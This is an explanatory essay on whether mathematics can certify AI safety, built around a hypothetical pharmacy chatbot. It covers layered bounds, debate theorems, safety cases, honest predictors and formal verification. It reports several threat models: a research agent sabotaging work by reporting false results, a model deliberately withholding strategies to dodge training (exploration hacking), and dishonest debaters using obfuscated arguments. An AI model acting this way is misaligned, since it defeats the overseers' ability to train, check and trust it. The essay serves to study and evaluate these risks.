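Bensalem and colleagues argue that an adequate design needs at least three layers because the relevant information becomes available at three times. A checker can examine the plan in advance, but it can't check the state of the corridor until the robot observes it, or the robot's path until the robot moves.

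In their worked example, the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. The figures are illustrative. If nothing else is known, the Fréchet bound gives

P(all three hold) ≥ 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

This is another form of the union bound, since the failure probabilities add up to 23%. If the layers failed independently, the probability that all three succeed would be 0.787. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the other two success probabilities rise to 94% and 96%, and the chain rule gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857.

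Strong layers can't make up for a weak one. If the operational layer drops to 75%, the Fréchet bound falls to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 99% lifts it only to 0.73.

The paper adds the probabilities that pairs of layers fail together to the Fréchet bound and presents the result as a better lower bound. The result is an upper bound, an error that matters for safety. In the paper's example, the formula gives 0.830, while the exact calculation from the same inputs gives 0.826. The chain-rule calculation should match the exact one, but it gives 0.857 because the illustrative inputs for the two calculations are inconsistent.

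### When layers share a model

If the same language model runs several layers, one weakness can make them fail together. Bensalem and colleagues leave the size of this effect as an open problem, but treat it as a question of how tight the bounds are. That is right for their design, which counts a run as safe only if every layer holds, because for given failure rates, failures that coincide affect fewer runs than failures spread across different runs.

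The effect is dangerous when one layer is a backup for another. Suppose the pharmacy assistant drafts a harmful reply in 1 of 1,000 conversations, and an output filter makes a mistake in 1 of 100. If these events are independent, a harmful reply gets through once in 100,000 conversations, which just meets the chain's target. But if the chain knows just the two rates, it can conclude only that this happens at most once in 1,000 conversations. This is the Fréchet upper bound for two events both happening, and it equals the rate of harmful replies without a filter.

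The chain rule instead calls for measuring how often the filter misses the harmful drafts that this assistant actually writes. If it misses half of them because both systems overlook the same drug interactions, harmful replies get through in one of every 2,000 conversations. Using different models should help, but Bensalem and colleagues note that leading models share much of their pretraining data.

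Certifying each layer separately also takes more testing than certifying the whole system. One way to keep three layers' combined failure rate below 1 in 100,000, with 95% overall confidence, is to establish with 98.3% confidence for each layer that its failure rate is at most 1 in 300,000 conversations. Even if the same conversations test all three layers, that takes about 1.2 million conversations without a failure, four times as many as testing the whole system.

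Separate results would at least show which layer is weak. But the architecture treats the language model as a fixed black box and leaves out training, so a new model requires new estimates for the layers. Each step in an agent's run also depends on earlier steps, so the standard bounds for independent data don't apply. Bensalem and colleagues call their formulas "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

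### What debate theorems prove

Contracts don't help when people can't recognise a wrong answer. In AI debate, two models argue over an answer and a person judges, ideally by deciding one small point instead of the whole question. The original theorems showed that debate could lead a judge with limited computing power to correct answers on extremely hard problems, provided the debaters had unlimited computing power and argued optimally.

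Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them with an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, so one of the claims about the ranges must be false. To find out which one, they would have to factor the number, which neither can do.

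In their protocol, one debater, the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a point that a person can judge. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't reliably point to a large error in those numbers, so it gains little from the obfuscation.

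The main theorem requires that the prover can answer every subquestion in an honest argument and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × e. If an argument needs all of its q steps to be right, ρ = q by the union bound. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works and the conclusion follows the majority, ρ = 4.

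Suppose an argument has d levels of subclaims. The theorem guarantees that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if training brings the debaters close enough to equilibrium that neither could gain ε/ρ^(d+1) or more by changing strategy. It also requires that each condition fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions.

With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy, but only if the gain and the rate of exceptions are each at most about 2.4 in a million. For the pharmacy chain's target of 1 in 100,000, both limits would be about 5 in 10 billion. The estimator's computing budget in the proof grows polynomially, but with two subclaims at each level, the first example allows more than 10¹⁴ calls to the prover's strategy for each unit of input length, ignoring constants. A trained estimator may need far less computation.

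An honest estimator can still beat a false argument on average, even an unstable one. When the stability condition fails, the protocol therefore yields fewer useful answers but does not reward false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose that an earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three of them found and corrected the error.

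### From a debate theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long used them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional cases rely on stable designs and known failure modes, whereas developers often discover what an AI system can do only after training it. A supplier may also update a model in ways its customers can't control. After such an update, all of the pharmacy chain's test results would be for an assistant it no longer runs.

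Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how a debate theorem could fit into a case of this kind. Their hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The case makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies in the game.
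2. At that point, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The debate theorem supports only part of the second claim. It links the agent's answers to those of an ideal process in which human judges, or a simulation of them, consider every possible argument and counterargument. The theorem does not show that this process finds the truth. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but their shared biases will not.

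The first claim has the largest gap. A model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Training would then appear to have converged even though better play was possible. Ruling this out requires evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get that evidence. They suggest several approaches, such as continuing to train one debater against a frozen opponent to see whether the opponent's reward falls.

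The third claim relies on continued training. Developers use debate to evaluate every answer or action during deployment and retrain the agent at regular intervals, so the agent faces the same pressure to be honest as before. This continual correction addresses the gap between test and use without assuming that next year's questions will resemble last year's.

The correction comes after the mistake, however. Let L be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, online learning theory can keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

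L × k × √T

The average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. But over the pharmacy chain's 10 million conversations a year, the bound would allow a loss equivalent to about 3,200 worst-case replies, ignoring constants, even with retraining after every conversation. The chain's target allows only 100. Retraining once a day would make k about 27,000, and the bound would exceed the loss from giving the worst possible reply every time.

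Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to low-stakes settings, where no small group of errors can do serious damage. Their agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report. The company then resets the data centre and uses the report only if it passes several debates. Repeating debates helps if they fail for different reasons, but not if they all rely on the same mistaken judge.

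A pharmacy is different because one reply about an overdose can kill someone. Even for the research agent, Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly, arguing that they mostly justify a system after development, whereas in established industries a safety case helps engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

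### An honest and disinterested predictor

Another proposal, from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is to train a model only to estimate the probability that statements are true, rather than to achieve results in the world. The training data would distinguish claims from facts, so a web page recommending a dose would become the statement that its author recommended that dose. The model would have to judge separately whether the advice is correct.

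Developers train the predictor to match the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and data set. They must not reward it for what happens after they release its predictions. It can predict that an announcement would cause a panic, but training never rewards it for causing or preventing one. A separate guardrail uses the predictor's estimates to withhold any answer whose release would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

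The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would raise the odds of that harm beyond a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss. C is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous share in any group. After training, the share in each group is therefore at most C × R. The share over all groups is an average of the group shares, so it is also at most C × R.

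The substantive claim is therefore that C × R is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Harming 100 users might require the predictor to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

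Nearly all of that reassurance comes from assuming independence. If one mistaken belief about mental illness led to all 10,000 approvals, and 1% of predictors held it, the probability of all 10,000 approvals would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues say the number is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But neural networks reuse what they learn across many questions, so mistakes with a common cause seem a more natural model than 10,000 independent ones.

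They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Estimating R by sampling would be particularly hard, since a randomly initialised network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one. A search for dangerous predictors could refute a claim that R is small by finding many of them in one group, but it couldn't prove the claim.

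Small risks can also add up when the predictor answers many questions. Suppose the guardrail lets each answer raise the log-odds of a disaster by at most 0.001. If the increases simply added up, 10,000 answers could raise the log-odds by 10, turning a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and treat safety over the whole deployment as a further condition that developers must check or assume.

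The proposal is also still a set of requirements, with no finished procedure for separating claims from facts across a large body of text. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, adversarial questions or agents built on top of the predictor. It measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, which may be wrong if the data don't reveal a hazard.

For the pharmacy chain, the main obstacle is the kind of harm involved. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare applies to disasters that need many coordinated mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues exclude honest errors caused by too little data or computing power. But an honest predictor can still give a wrong answer about a drug interaction, and one such answer can seriously harm a customer.

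## When does a valid theorem give false confidence?

A valid theorem can make people too confident in a system if they forget that the result depends on assumptions, or mistake its confidence level for the probability that the system is safe. These mistakes matter most when the theorem's bound on risk is very small, because even a small chance that an assumption is false can exceed that bound.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

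Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask how to read a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, which is a thousand times the report's figure. A more precise calculation wouldn't help, because it would change only the estimated risk if the argument is sound.

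The probabilities in this formula are degrees of belief, so the pharmacy chain can't use the 95% from its zero-failure test. It needs a prior, such as the earlier 90% belief that the harm rate is at most one in a million. With that prior and 300,000 clean conversations, conservative Bayesian inference gives a probability of at least 99.3% that the assistant meets its target, if the test was sound.

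Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test had a serious flaw, such as graders who all overlook one kind of harm, and that if it did, the assistant has a 50% chance of missing the target. The overall probability of a miss is then up to 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.7%. Testing ten times as many conversations would lower it only to 5.0%, but halving the chance of a flaw would lower it to 3.2%.

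Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper got the same scrutiny as those in top journals. Even in hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time.

A flaw can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In alignment, proof-checking software can catch nearly all calculation errors, but it can't detect when a developer has wrongly modelled related conversations as independent.

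Particle physics provides a closer parallel to a safety certificate. In 1999, physicists calculated that a collider at Brookhaven had less than a two in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter". Their argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have survived to observe the alternative. The flaw turned out to be harmless, because their corrected limit was even lower, at one in a trillion per year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a later collider, but nobody can be nearly that sure of the argument behind such a number.

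The weak point in the formula is P(X | not A). Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it, so a critic could choose one that makes almost any project look dangerous. They also consider whether doubt about an argument could lower the risk estimate as easily as raise it. It could for moderate risks, but when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Their conclusion holds even for someone with considerable doubt about their reasoning. A person who is 90% sure that the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand would still end up at about one in ten million.

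The best remedy is a second argument that would fail for different reasons. The later collider's safety analysis had three such arguments. Any black holes it produced should quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely. And if both arguments were wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. For the pharmacy chain, a second panel of graders with the same training wouldn't add much. Hospital admissions among its customers would be better evidence, because they don't depend on what graders notice.

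### The false confidence theorem

"False confidence" also has a technical meaning, from Balch, Martin and Ferson's *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017). Satellite operators use noisy tracking data to calculate the probability that two satellites will collide. As the data get worse, this probability eventually falls, because the possible positions spread over an area much larger than the collision zone. If the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined size, the calculated probability of a miss is always at least 99.5%, even when the satellites are heading straight for each other.

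The theorem applies to methods that turn data into a probability distribution over a continuous unknown quantity, as most Bayesian methods do, provided the distribution has a bounded density. Whatever the quantity's true value is, there is a false statement about it to which the method will assign at least 99% probability, at least 99% of the time. The same holds for any other probability and frequency below 100%.

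The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the method rarely gives it more than a 1% probability. The method therefore nearly always gives at least a 99% probability to the false statement that the true value is outside this region.

Most such statements don't matter in practice, for example that a harm rate differs from its true value in the tenth decimal place. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check case by case whether a false statement of practical interest is affected. This happens with satellites, because the collision zone is a small region.

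They also conclude that, on this question, "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong", which goes further than the theorem. If the true distances between satellites were spread evenly over an area much wider than the tracking error, the calculated probabilities would be right on average, since very few close encounters would be collisions, but they would still fail to warn the operators of the few pairs about to collide.

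The pharmacy chain faces a similar choice. With a 90% prior, the Bayesian method needs only 83,000 clean conversations to report 95%, but an assistant with a failure rate just above the target would pass 44% of the time, compared with 5% for the full zero-failure test. Both calculations are correct, but a customer who sees only "95%" can't tell which one the chain used.

### Can anyone put a number on a safety case?

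Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods for combining confidence in a safety case's many claims into one number. They altered the examples published by the methods' inventors and checked whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for this test.

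In one test case with 21 hazards, replacing good evidence about one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence lowered the safety score only from 0.80 to 0.77. Also merging 19 of the other hazards into a single entry lowered the score to 0.08, although the merge changed neither the system nor the evidence about it. With another method, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

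Counterexamples like these show that a method can mislead, but not how often it does in practice. The methods' inventors had little evidence on that either. Most offered only an example where the method gave a plausible answer, while one group ran an experiment with 31 students and another surveyed 21 safety experts.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) defend the use of numbers, noting that words can mislead too. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, people interpreted an assessment of a "fair chance" of success in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge that numbers can mislead. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers worried about seals in the cold.

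Their method assigns numbers only after reviewers agree that the argument is logically sound, so strong evidence for one claim can't hide a missing step elsewhere. It also accounts for why an argument has several parts. For example, two different checks of the same claim should raise confidence in it, but their earlier rules, which multiplied confidences or added up doubts, would lower it. They no longer recommend those rules for general use, and they argue that the new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That is encouraging, but the inputs are still expert judgements, and a record of correct predictions would be much stronger evidence.

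*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the earlier rules to part of a safety case for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The case argues that a model can't give meaningful help with cyberattacks. Reaching 95% confidence in a fragment with just seven components required 99.3% confidence in each one. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future.

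They also tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate some of the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate, since, as Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always reports "medium" confidence is perfectly repeatable.

### How much evidence is enough for release?

Standards for aircraft and car software specify how rigorous the safety work must be at each level of risk. Barrett and colleagues knew of no equivalent for frontier AI, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have done enough.

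Many developers compare a new system with an existing one, but Lee and colleagues point out that often nobody formally certified the existing one either. Harm can also accumulate over repeated comparisons. If each of ten releases is allowed to be 10% more harmful than the last, the final one can be 2.6 times as harmful as the original system.

A numerical target doesn't solve this problem unless someone justifies it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents an example safety case whose main claim has a target of 1 in 10,000. Its list of unresolved objections includes the fact that the target has no derivation and no confidence assessment. This disclosure is useful because a reader who saw only the target could easily mistake it for a measured result.

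### The case for guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in that model. This is attractive because a proof can cover every case in the model, including attacks that no tester would think to try. The specification can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise of zero failures, as Agustin Martinez Suñe points out in an online reply to critics.

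In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling medicines without them is. The comparison supports requiring evidence before release, but the evidence for a medicine comes mainly from trials on samples of patients. Those trials are more like the pharmacy chain's test conversations than like a proof about a world model.

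In 2026, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Kalai founded RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, to develop systems that are safe by design. They argue that testing can find failures but can't rule out whole classes of problems. They take cryptography as their model, where codes were repeatedly broken and patched until researchers defined security precisely and invented methods that met the definition under explicit assumptions. Some of those methods have withstood decades of attack and enormous increases in computing power.

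This is probably the strongest argument for guarantees, because cryptographers succeeded with a problem that had also seemed hopelessly informal. Their success doesn't mean every informal problem has such a solution. A cryptographer can define security by what an attacker learns from an encrypted message, whereas a definition of harmful medical advice has to account for the customer's body and what the customer does next. RESI plans to study impossibility results, how guarantees combine, and new mechanisms. It answers the question of whether this will be fast enough with "It has to be", which expresses urgency but provides no evidence.

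Others make a broader case for mathematics. The Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, calls it critical to understanding a technology's foundations rigorously. Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Santosh Vempala's view that rigorous principles emerge only when people write them down mathematically. Neither argument depends on mathematics producing a safety certificate.

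### What happened to the guaranteed safe AI programme?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. Its aims were to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

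The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop. ARIA cancelled that part. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall, one whose software has been mathematically proven to meet a specification.

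In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), programme director Nora Ammann set out the new plan. ARIA had moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and the first applications would be in cybersecurity. Ammann also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The new plan is more modest, since proving that a firewall follows its rules is much easier than proving that a chatbot gives safe advice, but it may be useful sooner. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also describes a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, where a specification can refer to stock levels and delivery times. The pharmacy chain could use such verified software to manage its medicines long before anyone can verify the assistant's advice.

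### The case against relying on guarantees

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the world model is the weakest part of the plan. Biology, chemistry and physics have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove much about the real world. In a reply, a supporter agrees with most of Dickson's specific criticisms but argues that formal methods are still worth pursuing because of more powerful adversaries and more mathematically sophisticated AI.

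A sound proof can use an over-approximate model, which allows everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. A critic of Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. A sound model of the pharmacy chain's customers would have to allow for someone misreading even the clearest warning, and might then rule out every reply that mentions a medicine. A narrower model would permit useful replies, but the proof wouldn't cover customers who behave in ways the model left out.

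Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that produce verified software but doesn't consider them a substitute for AI safety research, and argues that restricting developers to such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes the broadest case, in three steps:

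1. Alignment has no fixed target, because people's values conflict and change, and AI may itself change them.
2. Even with a fixed target, nobody can generally guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation after release.
3. Even a system that meets its target can contribute to harm when it interacts with people, institutions and other systems.

The second step relies partly on the hardness results discussed earlier, which concern worst cases. Großmann accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, so the title is more sweeping than the argument. The paper's point about scale is stronger. At the pharmacy chain's target rate, a service with a billion daily conversations would give 10,000 harmful replies a day.

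The third step concerns effects that a test of individual replies can't measure. Großmann cites a study that found predictive policing can reinforce itself, because police find more crime where they patrol more and the system uses those records to send them back. The pharmacy chain could have a similar problem if customers came to trust the assistant so much that they stopped talking to pharmacists. Pharmacists might then miss problems they would once have noticed, even if every reply was harmless. Großmann also cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than individual agents, but acknowledges that none of the experiments established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

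Großmann objects to guaranteed safe AI because its proofs are conditional on the world model and the specification. Supporters can accept this, since every theorem is conditional, but they need to show that someone can check whether the conditions hold for a system that matters.

### Using proofs to expose assumptions

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ammann writes that as verification expands, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to audit those carefully. On this view, much of a proof's value comes from showing exactly which assumptions people must examine.

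In 2024, Kalai and Vempala showed that hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact, are statistically unavoidable for models trained on certain kinds of data. According to Georgia Tech, their later research found that tests after training almost always penalise "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, so a model with a 10% chance of being right does better by guessing. If a wrong answer instead lost as many points as a right one gained, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. This analysis identifies a scoring rule that developers can change, but it doesn't certify any model.

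The mathematics of policy optimisation has been useful in the same way, by showing why a KL penalty can fail. But identifying an assumption doesn't make it true, so a certificate also needs evidence that its assumptions hold.

### What a certificate should state

Suppose the pharmacy chain draws 300,000 conversations at random from those in March and April, and its graders find no seriously harmful replies. To measure how much the graders miss, it also plants 20 harmful replies among the conversations, and they catch 18. A certificate that is hard to misread might look like this:

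| What to state | The chain's entry |
|---|---|
| System | One version of the assistant, with its instructions, filters and drug database; any change ends the certificate |
| Harm | Advice or omissions likely to cause serious injury, with the graders' written definition attached |
| Customers and dates | All the chain's customers in March and April |
| Main result | At most 1 reply per 100,000 that graders would judge seriously harmful, with 95% confidence |
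| Meaning of 95% | An assistant above this limit would pass at most 5% of the time; this is not the probability that the assistant is safe |
| Harm that graders miss | If real harms are as easy to catch as planted ones, at most 1.4 harmful replies per 100,000, with 90% confidence |
| Testing history | First version tested; the chain fixed the number of conversations beforehand |
| Assumptions secured by design | Random sampling; no changes to the assistant during the test |
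| Assumptions not checked | Real harms are as easy to catch as planted ones; later customers will ask similar questions |
| Not covered | Deliberate attacks, hidden triggers, and harm from customers consulting pharmacists less |
| Scale | Up to about 140 harmful replies a year if the 1.4 limit continues to hold |
| Outside review | Who looked for flaws, and which objections remain open |

The sixth row is weaker than the headline result because the graders caught 18 of the 20 planted harms, which is only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least 72% of similar harms. Dividing 1 per 100,000 by 0.72 gives 1.4 per 100,000, and the two 5% chances of error add up to 10%.

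Barrett and colleagues recommend that the reviewers include people from outside the company whose job is to find flaws in the safety case. If the chain also publishes a probability that the assistant meets its target, it should report that number separately, along with the prior and the estimated chance that the test was flawed.
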